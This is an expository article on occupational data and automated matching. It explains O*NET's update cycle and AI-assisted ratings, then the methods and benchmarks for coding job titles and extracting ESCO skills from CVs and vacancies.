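O*NET searches job adverts for software because surveys are too slow to keep up with it. Version 30.3 lists 176 "hot technologies", which appear often in adverts across all occupations, and marks more than 2,400 pairings of a technology with an occupation as "in demand". Job titles also come from adverts, as well as from survey respondents, professional associations and searches on a government careers site that found nothing. In February 2026 O*NET used adverts to update the job titles listed for 635 occupations. An unusual title like "people partner" has a better chance of getting in this way than through a survey that reaches each occupation every few years.

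O*NET has also begun to use AI for ratings. It started with vocational interests, which describe how far an occupation suits people with, say, artistic or social inclinations. In late 2023 it used machine learning to produce interest profiles for all 923 occupations. In 2025 it used ChatGPT, with expert review, to identify new tasks involving drones in 55 occupations. The larger changes came soon after that:

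- In December 2025, a method combining AI with expert judgement produced new work style ratings for 891 occupations.
- In February 2026, a method combining machine learning with expert judgement updated the interest profiles of 871 occupations.
- In May 2026, AI and experts produced the first ratings on 41 narrower interest areas, again for 891 occupations.

Workers used to rate work styles as part of the knowledge questionnaire, and version 30.0 added their answers for 78 occupations in August 2025. Four months later, the new method had covered more than eleven times as many occupations. The new method also replaced the importance ratings with a rating of each style's impact and a rank for how distinctive the style is of the occupation, so software written for the old ratings would misread the work styles file.

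O*NET's release notes contain no figures for how closely the AI-assisted ratings agree with workers' own answers. The method could be checked by running it on occupations that RTI has just surveyed and comparing the results. Without such a comparison, it is reasonable to trust the new ratings less than a good survey. They may still be better than a ten-year-old survey, which is the alternative for many occupations.

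Javalagi and Dahlke (2026), in *Updates to Occupational Interest Profiles and High-Point Codes for the O*NET Program*, based the February 2026 interest profiles on O*NET's own data, from version 30.0. If an occupation's tasks in that version were out of date, its interest profile would be too, despite its 2026 date.

### How old the ratings are

O*NET counts an occupation as updated after any change, including a new entry in its list of software. By this count, it updated an average of 843 occupations a year from 2017 to 2025, and all 923 in every year from 2022, according to O*NET (2026). In 2022, it published new survey data for only 80 occupations.

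The survey figures are the better guide to how old the ratings are. From 2015 to 2024, O*NET published new data from workers and experts for about 99 occupations a year. At that rate, it takes more than nine years to cover all 923. By August 2024, it had surveyed 881 occupations at least once and 771 of those more than once. The other 110 had a single round of data, which might be recent for a new occupation but very old for an established one. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025), which builds its own data from job postings, lists infrequent updates among O*NET's shortcomings.

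Later releases have refreshed much of the database but comparatively few of the survey ratings:

| Version | Released | New ratings from surveys and analysts | Other updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29.0 | August 2024 | Skills and abilities for 101 occupations, other ratings for 80 | Stricter rule for keeping tasks |
| 30.0 | August 2025 | 78 occupations | Links to detailed activities for 170 |
| 30.1 | December 2025 | None | Work styles for 891 |
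| 30.2 | February 2026 | None | Interests for 871, job titles for 635, Job Zones for 325 |
| 30.3 | May 2026 | None | Narrower interest areas for 891, software lists |
| 31.0 | August 2026 | Skills and abilities for 157, knowledge for 168, work activities and context for 177 | Detailed activities for 205 |

Version 31.0 had more than twice as many newly rated occupations as the year before. But versions 30.0 and 31.0 together included new ratings of work activities for at most 255 occupations. Version 30.3 had such ratings for 894 occupations, so at least 639 of those, or about 71%, still had the ratings they had in 2024.

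The age of the data also varies within a single record. A human resources specialist's software list might be a few months old, the work styles a year old and the knowledge ratings much older. Every row has a date and a source, so developers can check how old a rating is and could give old ones less weight. Other old data dates from when O*NET adopted the 2018 edition of the SOC, which federal agencies revise only occasionally. O*NET rated 53 reorganised occupations by combining their predecessors' ratings, marked the results "Analyst - Transition", and planned to replace them with survey data later.

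A Stanford working paper from October 2026 tested how well O*NET's current task lists describe the work in six occupations. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026) reports that the researchers interviewed 132 workers, turned their accounts into 202 tasks and asked 318 other workers to rate them. O*NET version 31.0 listed 118 tasks for the same occupations. The new list contained 79 duties with no equivalent in O*NET and reworded 58 others. The researchers also checked both lists against reports from workers who had not helped build the new one. The new list covered 89% of the tasks in those reports, and O*NET covered 79%.

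For matching, though, the comparison with job adverts matters more. The new list matched 72.5% of the activities employers mentioned, only slightly more than O*NET's 70.2%. Much of what O*NET lacks seems to be work that employers do not advertise either. Better task lists could help a jobseeker whose CV describes such work, but would do little to help a program read vacancies. Six occupations are too few to show how O*NET does overall.

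### What changes do to software built on older files

Corrections and redesigns can cause trouble for software that was working well. One example is the Job Zone, a number for how much education, experience and training an occupation needs. Programs can use it to filter out jobs far above or below a person's level. O*NET had five zones until February 2026, when it merged the lowest two. The merged zone is named "Job Zone 1-2" but has the number 2 in the files.

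A program that searches the new files for Zone 1 jobs finds none and gets no error message. If a service stored a dishwasher's CV as Zone 1 but takes the zones for new vacancies from version 30.2 or later, it will classify a dishwashing job, now in Zone 2, as a step up. This has no effect if the service allows a difference of one zone, but if it requires an exact match, the dishwasher loses the most suitable vacancies.

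An occupation's zone can also change back and forth. The release notes for versions 28.1 and 30.3 both list computer systems analysts as moving from Zone 3 to Zone 4, so O*NET had apparently put them back in Zone 3 between late 2023 and May 2026. Most Zone 4 occupations require a four-year degree, while Zone 3 usually means vocational training or a two-year degree. When the analysts were back in Zone 3, a service with an up-to-date copy could have treated four-year graduates as overqualified for these jobs, while a service still using version 28.1 would have had the correct zone.

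The May 2026 release split the O*NET skills file into essential and transferable skills, renamed "Technology Skills" as "Software Skills", and changed several column names and identifiers. O*NET also stopped updating the files on work values and tools, although developers can keep using the versions from release 30.2. It published a guide to the new names and codes. A program that looks for a file that no longer exists will fail visibly. A less visible risk is that a company puts off adapting its software and keeps using its old copy, which lacks the new ratings in version 31.0.

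O*NET's next large change will be to work context, which it plans to expand from 57 to 81 elements in a future release. The plans, published in September 2026, add elements such as remote work, work-related travel and electronic monitoring of performance. These would be useful for matching, since many jobseekers care more about remote work than about most of the existing elements. But if O*NET surveys 177 occupations a year, it would need about five years to rate every occupation on the new elements. It may finish sooner, because it presents the new definitions as a basis for AI-assisted data collection.

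In the meantime, developers will have to handle the gaps. A program that treats a missing rating as zero will record that software developers never work from home. A program that compares occupations element by element also needs the same elements for each, so it cannot directly compare a profile with 57 elements to one with 81.

O*NET may change further. In June 2026 the Department of Labor asked the public, in *Modernizing Federal Workforce Information Tools* (2026), how to make it more timely, more detailed and easier to connect to other systems, with comments due by 10 August.

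How quickly a change reaches users depends on how a service gets its data. O*NET's web service always supplies the latest version, so scores can change overnight even if the company hasn't changed its program. A downloaded copy stays the same until someone replaces it. O*NET archives past releases, so it is possible to work out later why a program rejected a candidate, but only if the company recorded which version it was using that day.

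## Assigning a job title to an occupation code

A matching program must link a job title to an ESCO or O*NET record before it can use that record. Researchers call this step occupation coding or job title normalisation. A program can learn to assign codes from examples that people have already coded, search the taxonomy for the label most similar to the title, or have a language model choose from a shortlist.

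### Classifiers that learn from coded examples

A trained classifier learns which words tend to go with which codes from thousands of job titles or descriptions that experts have coded. For a new title, it scores every code it has learned and returns the one with the highest score.

The drawback of training a classifier is that it needs examples of every occupation. *Efficient Text Encoders for Labor Market Analysis* (Decorte, Van Hautte and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of Carotene, which sorted job titles using a taxonomy of more than 4,000 titles, and of its successor DeepCarotene. Real collections of examples are also very uneven. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) uses 36,179 job descriptions from a study of lymphoma patients in eastern Asia. The most common occupation had 2,251 descriptions,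 but half of the 389 occupations had 26 or fewer.

A classifier also cannot return a code that was absent from its training data. If ESCO adds an occupation, someone has to label examples with its code and retrain the classifier.

Trained classifiers do best on data that resembles their training data. Langezaal and colleagues collected published results for automatic coding tools. When the test and training data came from the same source, the tools got 46% to 79% of cases right at the most detailed level. Two classifiers for ISCO-88, the edition before ISCO-08, scored 46% and 61%. On the lymphoma data, which was new to them, three existing tools scored 18% to 26%. One of the three, AUTONOC, had scored 65% on the Canadian data its developers used.

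Some of AUTONOC's fall in accuracy probably comes from converting Canadian codes to ISCO-88. The three tools also read only the job title, although the data included tasks and employers. Even so, a company choosing a coding tool should give little weight to an accuracy figure measured on the vendor's own data.

### Searching for the nearest label

Retrieval can work without any coded examples. The program turns the job title into an embedding, does the same for every label in the taxonomy, and returns the occupation with the most similar label. It usually measures similarity with the cosine from the "people partner" example. For two lists a and b of n numbers each, the formula is:

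cosine similarity (a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists, in the same sense as before.

In the earlier example, "people partner" had the invented numbers (4, 3) and a similarity of 0.96 to "human resources officer". Suppose that "human resources manager" has the numbers (12, 5), whose length is 13. Its similarity to "people partner" is (4×12 + 3×5) ÷ (5×13), or 0.97. The program would choose the manager by a margin of 0.01 and put the CV in ISCO-08 group 1212 instead of 2423. If ESCO listed "people partner" as an alternative label for the officer, the title would match that label exactly, with a similarity of 1, and the program would choose the officer.

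The evidence is against having a program search every alternative label. Saroglou and colleagues used ESCO version 1.1.1 to code their 542 Ethiopian vacancies. With a general-purpose embedding model and only the preferred labels, they coded 204 vacancies correctly from the titles. When they added the descriptions and each alternative label as separate entries to search, the number fell to 186. An extra label can help the program match an unusual title, but it can also make a wrong occupation the closest match.

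Embeddings can also give too much weight to the wrong part of a job title. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, studied 752.6 million adverts posted on five Chinese recruitment platforms between January 2022 and June 2026. Nearest-neighbour search put "Health-checkup client manager (weekends off)", a sales job, with clinical laboratory physicians. The similarity came from the industry, not the work.

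Other titles contain too little information for any method to code them from the title alone. One of the Ethiopian adverts was for a "Subject Specialist" to teach secondary school students. A program that compared the full text with ESCO returned "secondary school teacher". Another program, which compared only the words that seemed to name the occupation, returned "securities analyst".

### Training on ESCO's own labels

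Developers can adapt a general embedding model to job titles by training it on pairs of titles that mean the same thing. ESCO is a convenient source of pairs because it lists many names for each occupation. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2025* (Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest whose organisers automatically generated training pairs from ESCO in English, Spanish and German. For example, "personnel administrator" and "HR rep" are both names for a human resources officer and could form a pair.

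The usual training method, contrastive learning, takes a batch of pairs and rewards the model for placing each title closer to its own partner than to the partners of the other titles. For one title, the quantity that training tries to reduce is:

loss = −ln ( e^(k × s) ÷ sum of e^(k × sᵢ) )

Here s is the title's similarity to its own partner, sᵢ is its similarity to each partner in the batch, including its own, and k is a fixed multiplier. For example, suppose a batch has two pairs and k is 20. If "HR rep" has a similarity of 0.6 to its partner, "personnel administrator", and 0.8 to the unrelated partner "sales agent", the loss is about 4. Training then adjusts the model to raise the first similarity and lower the second. If the two values swap, the loss falls to about 0.02.

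ESCO's gaps and errors enter the model through these pairs. No pair contains "people partner", so the model has to rely on what it learned about those words from general text. The older copy of ESCO lists "human resources manager" as another name for the officer, so a pair made from it would teach the model that the two jobs are the same. An occupation missing from ESCO supplies no pairs. The method also treats the partners from all other pairs in a batch as wrong matches, so it can push apart titles that employers use interchangeably if ESCO files them under two similar occupations.

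Saroglou and colleagues made 210,175 pairs by matching job titles from their Ethiopian data with ESCO labels. Training on them raised the number of correctly coded vacancies from 204 to 292. But the pairs covered only 1,156 of ESCO's 3,007 occupations, so the model had no training examples for the other 62%. The researchers kept the test titles out of the training pairs, but the test and training titles came from the same Ethiopian collection, so the gain would probably be smaller in another country.

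JobBERT-V3, a model from the Belgian company TechWolf, learns what job titles mean from job adverts instead of relying on ESCO's list of titles. Decorte, De Lange and Van Hautte (2025), in *Multilingual JobBERT for Cross-Lingual Job Title Matching*, started with 5.3 million US adverts from 2020 to 2024, each with a title and at least five ESCO skills, and trained the model to place each title near the skills from its advert. If employers advertise for "people partners" and ask for skills in recruitment and employment law, the model can learn what the title means even if ESCO doesn't list it.

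ESCO still matters, because a skill missing from it cannot help to tell two titles apart. The other limitation is that the German, Spanish and Chinese titles are a language model's translations of the American ones, which nobody checked. The translations brought the total to 21.1 million, but a German title with no American equivalent would be missing.

### What the ranking scores measure

TechWolf entered JobBERT-V3 in TalentCLEF 2025, where teams had to rank a pool of job titles by how well they matched a given title. The organisers built the test from real job applications. Annotators decided which titles matched, and reviewers later changed 28.4% of those decisions. In the English test, each of the 116 given titles had about 33 correct matches in a pool of 769.

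The contest scored systems by mean average precision (MAP), which is higher when correct matches are nearer the top of the list. For each title, the organisers go down the ranked list and, at every correct match, calculate the share of results so far that are correct. They average these shares for each title, then average the results over all titles. If a title has two correct matches and the system ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75.

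The best system had a MAP of 0.534 averaged over English, Spanish and German. JobBERT-V3 came second with 0.517, and the organisers' baseline scored 0.360. The best systems used models with about 500 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and outscored some with 7 billion. JobBERT-V3 did nearly as well when the given title was in English and the pool was in another language, scoring 0.498 to 0.515.

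The contest in which JobBERT-V3 had a MAP of 0.517 compared titles with other titles and involved no ESCO version or occupation code, so the score does not mean that the model codes 52% of titles correctly. *WorkRB* (De Lange, Deniz and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on the harder task of finding the right ESCO entry. Over 72 datasets in many languages, it had a MAP of 0.256, compared with 0.125 for a general embedding model and 0.025 for a keyword search. On English alone, the older JobBERT-V2 scored 0.389. The datasets use different versions of ESCO, and the main English dataset has 2,942 occupations, nearly 100 fewer than ESCO has now.

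Choosing a system by its MAP can also be a mistake in occupation coding, where often only the first answer counts. Decorte, De Lange and Van Hautte compared JobBERT-V3 with E5-Instruct, a general model about twice its size, on the contest's validation data. JobBERT-V3 had the higher MAP in all four languages, but E5-Instruct placed the first correct title closer to the top in all four, as measured by the average of 1 divided by that title's position. In German, E5-Instruct scored 0.571 on this measure and JobBERT-V3 scored 0.506. JobBERT-V3 would therefore be the better choice for showing a recruiter a page of similar titles, while E5-Instruct might be better for assigning a single code.

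### Masculine and feminine job titles

In Spanish and German, many job titles change with the worker's gender. A nurse is "enfermero" or "enfermera" in Spanish, and a coding program should treat the two alike. TalentCLEF 2025 tested this by giving each system both forms and comparing the rankings with rank-biased overlap, a measure that gives more weight to the top of the lists and equals 1 if they are identical.

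The two most accurate systems scored 0.976 and 0.971, although neither team had taken specific steps to reduce gender bias. The least consistent system scored 0.780. Two teams had perfect scores. NLPnorth used a classification-based system, which may have put both forms of a title in the same class. Ixa translated the titles into English, which removed most of the gender marking. But its MAP for Spanish and German was only 0.171, about half the baseline's, so it ranked titles badly for both men and women.

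The 2026 contest moved from titles to whole documents. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* (Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which teams ranked CVs for each vacancy, with 40 vacancies and 476 artificial CVs each in English and in Spanish. The best system had a MAP of 0.714, and the baseline had 0.383. The rise from 0.534 the year before does not measure progress, because the task is different.

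For the gender test, the organisers changed only the details in each CV that reveal gender, such as names and job titles. Rank-biased overlap ranged from 0.696 to 0.990. A team that masked demographic details came fifth, behind four that reported no such step. The organisers warn that a high score shows only that a system's rankings are stable under these changes. Men's and women's CVs can also differ in career breaks or part-time work, and this test could not detect whether a system penalised those.

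### Language models with and without a shortlist

The simplest way to use a language model is to ask it for the code. Chen and colleagues tried this with six frontier models on Chinese job titles, and the models made up codes or gave the wrong ones for 80% to 100% of the titles. Saroglou and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Gemini also often invented ESCO codes and labels.

In October 2024, Achananuparp and Lim gave seven models official titles from the 2019 edition of O*NET-SOC and asked for the eight-digit codes (*A Multi-Stage Framework with Taxonomy-Guided Reasoning for Occupation Classification*, 2025). GPT-4o was right for 91% of titles, Gemini 1.5 Pro for 55% and the small Llama 3 8B for 8%.

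The findings can be reconciled because they concern different kinds of job titles. An official title has exactly one code, which a model may have memorised. Chinese employers write titles like "Love to win—sales rep—five insurances", so a model has to work out what the job is before it can recall a code. Models have probably also seen far more text about O*NET than about China's official classification.

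A shortlist removes the need to remember codes. Achananuparp and Lim used three steps:

1. The language model reads the job title and the employer's name, suggests an O*NET occupation and explains why. The prompt contains one worked example that includes O*NET's own description of the occupation.
2. The program turns the suggestion and explanation into an embedding and finds the ten most similar O*NET occupations. It does not search with the original title, because the model's explanation is closer to O*NET's wording.
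3. The language model ranks the ten candidates, and the program takes the first.

The three-step method was tested on 11,920 jobs from online profiles in the United States. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the first choice was correct for 49% of the jobs using only the first step, 66% using the first two, and 81% using all three. The shortlist helped weaker models even more. Llama 3 8B went from 6% with the first step alone to 76% with all three. By the same test, the codes that the data company Lightcast had supplied with the jobs were correct for 63%.

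The 81% is probably too high. The jobs had no correct codes to compare with, so the researchers had GPT-4o pick the best code from those the competing methods had suggested, or reject them all. They checked GPT-4o's choices against one person's judgement on 100 jobs and reported a correlation of 82%. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo come from the same company and may make similar mistakes. The researchers had also removed titles longer than seven words or with unusual characters, which are often the hard ones. All the models in the test are now old, though, and current ones would probably choose better from the same shortlist.

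Langezaal and colleagues tested a similar method against human coding. Their program compares a job description with the official ISCO-88 entries and retrieves the 30 most similar. The entries include definitions, tasks and notes on borderline cases. A small language model, Qwen3-14B, cuts the 30 to five and chooses one, using rules like those human coders follow. Because the model can give different answers for the same job, the program runs this five times and takes the most common answer.

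The system coded 42.6% of 36,062 descriptions correctly to four digits and 70.7% to the first digit. The search included the correct code among its 30 candidates for 87.8% of descriptions, and the language model kept it in its final five for 69.4%. So of the roughly 57 points of error at four digits, about 12 arose because the search missed the code, 18 because the model dropped it from the list, and 27 because the model chose another of the five. Taking the nearest entry alone would have coded 34.5% correctly, so the language model added about eight points.

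Unlike a trained classifier, this method needs only the official text of the classification. When ESCO publishes a new version, a developer could simply replace the old entries with the new ones. But the method is expensive. Chen and colleagues estimated that choosing from a shortlist or from the full list would cost about ¥9.7 million per 100 million titles, or roughly ¥73 million for all of their adverts.

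The researchers classified the platforms' job categories rather than individual adverts. Employers choose a category for each advert, such as "Internet/AI > back-end development > .NET", from only a few thousand. A language model matched each category once to O*NET-SOC, China's 2022 classification and a list of 1,267 occupations that the researchers had made. Every advert then received the codes of its category, and the program used embeddings only for adverts without one. This method takes little computation and is consistent, but it depends on employers picking the right category, and one wrong match gives the wrong code to every advert in that category.

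### How often trained people agree

The three studies that count correct first choices have very different results, and the source of the "correct" answers differs too.

| Study | What it coded | Taxonomy | Who decided the correct code | First choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saroglou and colleagues | 542 Ethiopian vacancies, from titles | ESCO 1.1.1, 3,007 occupations | Trained staff | 53.9% |
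| Achananuparp and Lim | 11,920 US jobs, from title and employer | O*NET-SOC 2019, 1,016 occupations | GPT-4o | 81.1% |
| Langezaal and colleagues | 36,062 Asian job descriptions | ISCO-88, 390 four-digit groups | Two coding centres, with a third coder settling disagreements | 42.6% |

People also often disagree about codes. Across the studies that Langezaal and colleagues cite, trained coders agreed with each other in 44% to 89% of cases. On the lymphoma data, pairs of coding centres agreed 51% to 56% of the time. The same coder can also give the same description different codes on different days.

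Langezaal and colleagues conclude that their program approaches human level, since 42.6% is not far below 51%. This comparison favors the program, because it sets the program's accuracy against the rate at which two human coders agree. Suppose that every description has one correct code, that each coder finds it with probability p, and that the two rarely make the same mistake. They will then agree in about p × p of the cases, so agreement of 51% to 56% implies that each coder is right about 71% to 75% of the time, far above 42.6%. Coders with the same training probably share some mistakes, so the real figure may be lower, but an individual coder is still likely to be right more often than two coders agree.

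The assumption that each job has one correct code is also doubtful. ISCO-88 puts bookkeepers in group 3433 and accounting and bookkeeping clerks in 4121. The two groups do very similar tasks and differ mainly in skill level, which people rarely mention when they describe their jobs. The program coded only 2.3% of the bookkeepers correctly and put 55.5% of them with the clerks. It correctly coded 95.1% of primary school teachers, whose titles are rarely ambiguous.

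Other errors are disagreements about how specific the code should be. Human coders gave 7.1% of the descriptions the code 6110, for crop growers in general, because the information was not detailed enough for a full four-digit code. The program put nearly half of these in 6111, field crop and vegetable growers, which belongs to the same broader group. These answers count as wrong in the test, but accepting them would raise the program's accuracy by more than three percentage points.

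Human coders sometimes assign different codes to the same job title, which limits what a classifier's accuracy score can mean but does not set a strict maximum on it. A classifier trained on one team's codes can learn that team's habits and agree with the team more often than an outside expert would. Its accuracy score would then be higher, but that would not help an employer who interprets the borderline cases differently.

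### When to leave a job uncoded

A program can leave some job titles without a code. *JobHop v2* (Johary, Bied and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 355,315 career histories from CVs provided by VDAB, the public employment service in Flanders. A language model extracted each job's title and description and wrote a standardised version of the title. A commercial classifier then assigned codes from ESCO version 1.1.2, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1.

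The program first gives the classifier the original title and description, and accepts its top code if the confidence is above 0.45. Otherwise, it gives the classifier the standardised title and accepts the top code only if the confidence is above 0.85. If that also fails, it marks the job as unknown. In an invented example, the classifier codes "people partner" as human resources officer with a confidence of 0.40, so the program rejects the code. The language model has standardised the title as "HR officer", for which the classifier returns the same code with a confidence of 0.92, and the program accepts it. The second threshold is higher because the standardised title is a guess, and the classifier can return a high confidence even when that guess is wrong.

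The program coded 93.0% of nearly two million jobs at the first attempt. The second attempt coded only 1,484 more, about 1% of those that had failed the first, and 6.9% of all jobs stayed unknown. The 0.45 threshold is low for a policy that Johary and colleagues describe as putting quality before coverage. Even if the scores were accurate probabilities, a code that scored just above it would be wrong more often than right. Their evaluation on 200 CVs checked the extracted text, such as titles, employers and dates, but not the ESCO codes, so it is unclear how many of the accepted codes are correct.

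A stricter threshold leaves more work for people. For an earlier trained tool, Langezaal and colleagues estimate that accepting only codes with at least 95% confidence would save coders between 20% and 56% of their work. When the tool only suggested codes and experts made every decision, they saved 37.5%, and coding quality did not suffer.

An experienced coder handles about 2,700 jobs a month, so checking the whole Flemish dataset by hand would take one person more than 60 years. But checking a random sample of 500 accepted codes would take about four working days and give a usable estimate of how often the classifier is wrong.

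## Finding skills in CVs and vacancies

After coding the job title, a program looks for skills in the rest of the document. The people partner's CV mentions "onboarding and payroll", which the program has to turn into ESCO skills before it can compare them with a vacancy. It can mark each phrase that names a skill and link that phrase to an ESCO entry, or it can label the whole sentence with every ESCO skill it implies.

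### Linking phrases and labelling sentences

Phrase linking uses two models. A phrase finder marks where each skill begins and ends, so in "onboarding and payroll" it should mark two separate skills. A linker then finds the ESCO entry with the most similar label for each one, as with job titles. It should match "payroll" to "manage payroll", but might match "onboarding" to "train employees" or "recruit employees", depending on the model. If the phrase finder marks "onboarding and payroll" as one phrase, the linker returns a single entry for both, and one of the skills in the CV is missed.

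In sentence labelling, the program compares the whole line of the CV with all 13,939 ESCO skills, without first picking out phrases, and keeps the skills above a set similarity. Because the line also contains "people partner", the program might return "recruit employees" as well as "manage payroll", although the applicant never mentioned recruiting. A single embedding has to represent everything in the line, so it may not be very close to either onboarding or payroll.

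Saroglou and colleagues compared the two designs on 920 sentences from English-language vacancies. Top-1 accuracy was 39.7% for phrase linking and 22.1% for sentence labelling. For a sentence about "strong Java skills" and "the web layer", phrase linking returned the Java programming language and web programming. Sentence labelling returned "provide assistance with job search" and "recruit employees", apparently because the sentence began by announcing a vacancy. Phrase linking makes a suggestion for every phrase, which may have helped it in this comparison. Its best accuracy was 32.6% when scored phrase by phrase.

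Both figures leave out the hardest cases. Before scoring, the researchers removed the 981 of 2,406 skill phrases (41%) that had no ESCO label. Zhang, van der Goot and Plank (2024), who used the same collection in *Entity Linking in the Job Market Domain*, explain that annotators left a phrase unlabelled if it was too vague or if ESCO had no entry for it. A system in real use would receive those phrases too.

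Sentence labelling does much better with a model trained for the job, which Saroglou and colleagues did not use. Decorte and colleagues trained one called ConTeXT-match, which compares each skill with every word in the sentence:

match (sentence, skill) = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Here c is the cosine similarity between the skill and one word, and w is the weight of that word. The weights add up to 1 and are larger for words closer to the skill. Suppose "manage payroll" has similarities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9 to "onboarding", "and" and "payroll", and the weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The match is 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.72, or 0.75. A plain average would be only 0.40, because "onboarding" and "and" would count as much as "payroll".

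ConTeXT-match's first suggestion was correct for 51% of test sentences from mostly technical adverts and 38% of those from another set. Saroglou and colleagues drew their sentences from the same two collections. The results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the choice of model matters at least as much as the choice between phrases and sentences.

### Why skills are harder to code than titles

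ESCO has more than four times as many skills as occupations. A job normally gets one occupation code, but a sentence may contain no skills or many, so the program also has to determine how many to assign. Employers often imply a skill without naming it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "being able to work together", which corresponds to ESCO's "plan teamwork". For a harder phrase, "You can ride a bike", one of their models returned "sell bicycles".

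Employers' wording, which often differs from ESCO's, is a bigger difficulty than the size of the list. De Lange and colleagues tested a model called CurriculumMatch on two tasks that both involved ranking nearly 14,000 skills. It matched ESCO's own alternative labels to skills quite reliably, with a mean average precision of 0.882, but scored 0.473 on sentences from English job adverts.

There are also few labelled examples to learn from. The test set Zhang and colleagues used contains 455 different ESCO skills, about 3% of the list. Labelling is slow, and people disagree about the labels. When Decorte and colleagues had 12 AI experts label 111 US adverts in full, each advert took about half an hour.

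They measured agreement with F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of a program's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct labels that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If an advert has six skills and a program returns four, three of them correct, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.60. When two experts labelled the same advert and the researchers scored one expert's labels against the other's, the average F1 was 0.44. ConTeXT-match scored about 0.40 on these adverts. As with job titles, two people who are each usually right can still disagree often, so the similar scores don't show that ConTeXT-match is nearly as good as an expert.

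### Training on sentences that a language model writes

Most recent systems get around the shortage of training examples by having a language model write them. Developers give the model the name and description of an ESCO skill and ask for sentences an employer might use to request that skill. For "manage payroll", it might write "You will make sure our 300 staff are paid correctly every month". Each sentence and its skill form a training pair. Decorte and colleagues trained ConTeXT-match on 138,260 such pairs, with up to ten sentences per skill.

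Sun (2026), in *Contrastive Bi-Encoder Models for Multi-Label Skill Extraction*, applied the method to Chinese adverts. Sun translated ESCO's skills into Chinese, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote three kinds of sentence: some for a single skill, some for two skills from the same ESCO group, and some with no skill at all, such as descriptions of company benefits. The sentences without skills taught a filter to discard irrelevant text. The others trained an embedding model with this loss, averaged over several wrong skills for each sentence:

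loss = max (0, 0.5 − similarity to the correct skill + similarity to a wrong skill)

Suppose the payroll sentence has a similarity of 0.7 to "manage payroll" and 0.4 to a wrong skill. The loss is 0.5 − 0.7 + 0.4, or 0.2, so training pushes the two similarities further apart. Once they differ by at least 0.5, the loss is zero and that pair no longer affects training.

Sun tested the whole system on real adverts from a recruitment site, drawn from a sample of 500 that people had labelled with ESCO skills. Sun reports an F1 of 0.72 when the system returns its top five skills and 0.80 when it returns every skill above its usual threshold. A plain version of the model, trained only on single-skill sentences, reached 0.69 by the threshold measure. The most common error was missing a skill, partly because the filter discards some sentences that contain skills before they reach the matching model.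 In a separate test of 1,000 sentences, it discarded about 13% of those that contained a skill.

These scores are far above the 0.40 for ConTeXT-match, but the difference probably lies mostly in the labels. The Chinese adverts had fewer labelled skills, and finding the few most obvious skills in an advert is much easier than finding all of them. A program that returns five skills, all correct, for an advert with n correct skills has an F1 of 10 ÷ (5 + n), which falls below 0.72 once n reaches nine. The Chinese adverts must therefore typically have had fewer than nine labelled skills each. In the American test adverts, the experts found an average of 34 distinct skills, even after grouping equivalent ones.

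Meisenbacher and colleagues kept only matches with a similarity of at least 0.87 because they wanted labels they could trust. They estimate that 86% of the matches on US adverts were correct (precision) and that the system found 58% of the skill statements (recall). These estimates rely largely on language models' judgements of which matches were correct. When two people checked 39 matches that scored exactly 0.87, one accepted 87% of them and the other 56%.

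### What the written sentences cannot teach

A language model can write examples only for skills that ESCO already lists, and its sentences are tidier than real ones. Decorte and colleagues found that each generated sentence tends to be about one skill, so during training they joined it to another random sentence. Without this step, the share of correct skills that the model they trained ranked in its top five fell from 68% to 58% on one set of development data.

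Zhang and colleagues had a more discouraging result. A linker trained only on 120,000 artificial advert sentences had a top-1 accuracy of 12.8%. The same kind of model, trained on Wikipedia and never on ESCO, reached 23.3%, and adding the artificial sentences raised that only to 23.6%. These were small, older models, but broad knowledge of how people refer to things evidently helped them more than the artificial sentences did.

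Training on adverts may not carry over to other documents. *UniSkill* (2026), a paper on matching university courses to ESCO skills, reports that adding artificial advert sentences to the training data worsened performance on course descriptions. CVs are also worded differently from adverts. An advert asks for "experience of running payroll", while an applicant may write "payroll, 4,000 staff, SAP". The skill extraction tests described above all use vacancies, so it is unclear how much accuracy a program loses on CVs. In 2026, Gasco and colleagues used artificial CVs, but they scored the ranking of whole CVs, not the skills found in each. Artificial documents also lack the odd layouts and varied structure of real profiles, as *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) acknowledges about its own data.

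Some developers ask for more varied sentences. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) describes sentences for each skill at beginner, intermediate and advanced level. This should help a model recognise a skill however an employer phrases it, but beginners and experts still get the same ESCO code.

Errors in ESCO can also get into the training data. When Decorte and colleagues added ESCO's alternative labels as extra training pairs, performance on the technical adverts fell from 81% to 76%. They suspect that wrong labels, such as "Live Script" as another name for JavaScript, caused the drop. Veys, Gasco and Decorte (*Grading the Unannotated*, 2026) checked 30 pairs of preferred and alternative labels that shared few words and found that about 10% did not mean the same thing. For example, ESCO lists "appraise sizable goods" as another name for "assess seizable goods".

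A skill's label can also differ in meaning from its description. ESCO's skill "guide staff" sounds like ordinary management, but the description restricts it to keeping a team informed about the rules for grants. A language model that reads the description will write sentences about grants, while a program that searches only the labels will assign the skill to any team leader.

### When the right answer counts as wrong

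Most of these tests record only one correct ESCO entry for each skill mentioned, even if several would fit. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an advert expects the applicant to "develop your team", and the recorded answer is "manage a team". One of their models chose "shape organisational teams based on competencies", a defensible reading, and got no credit.

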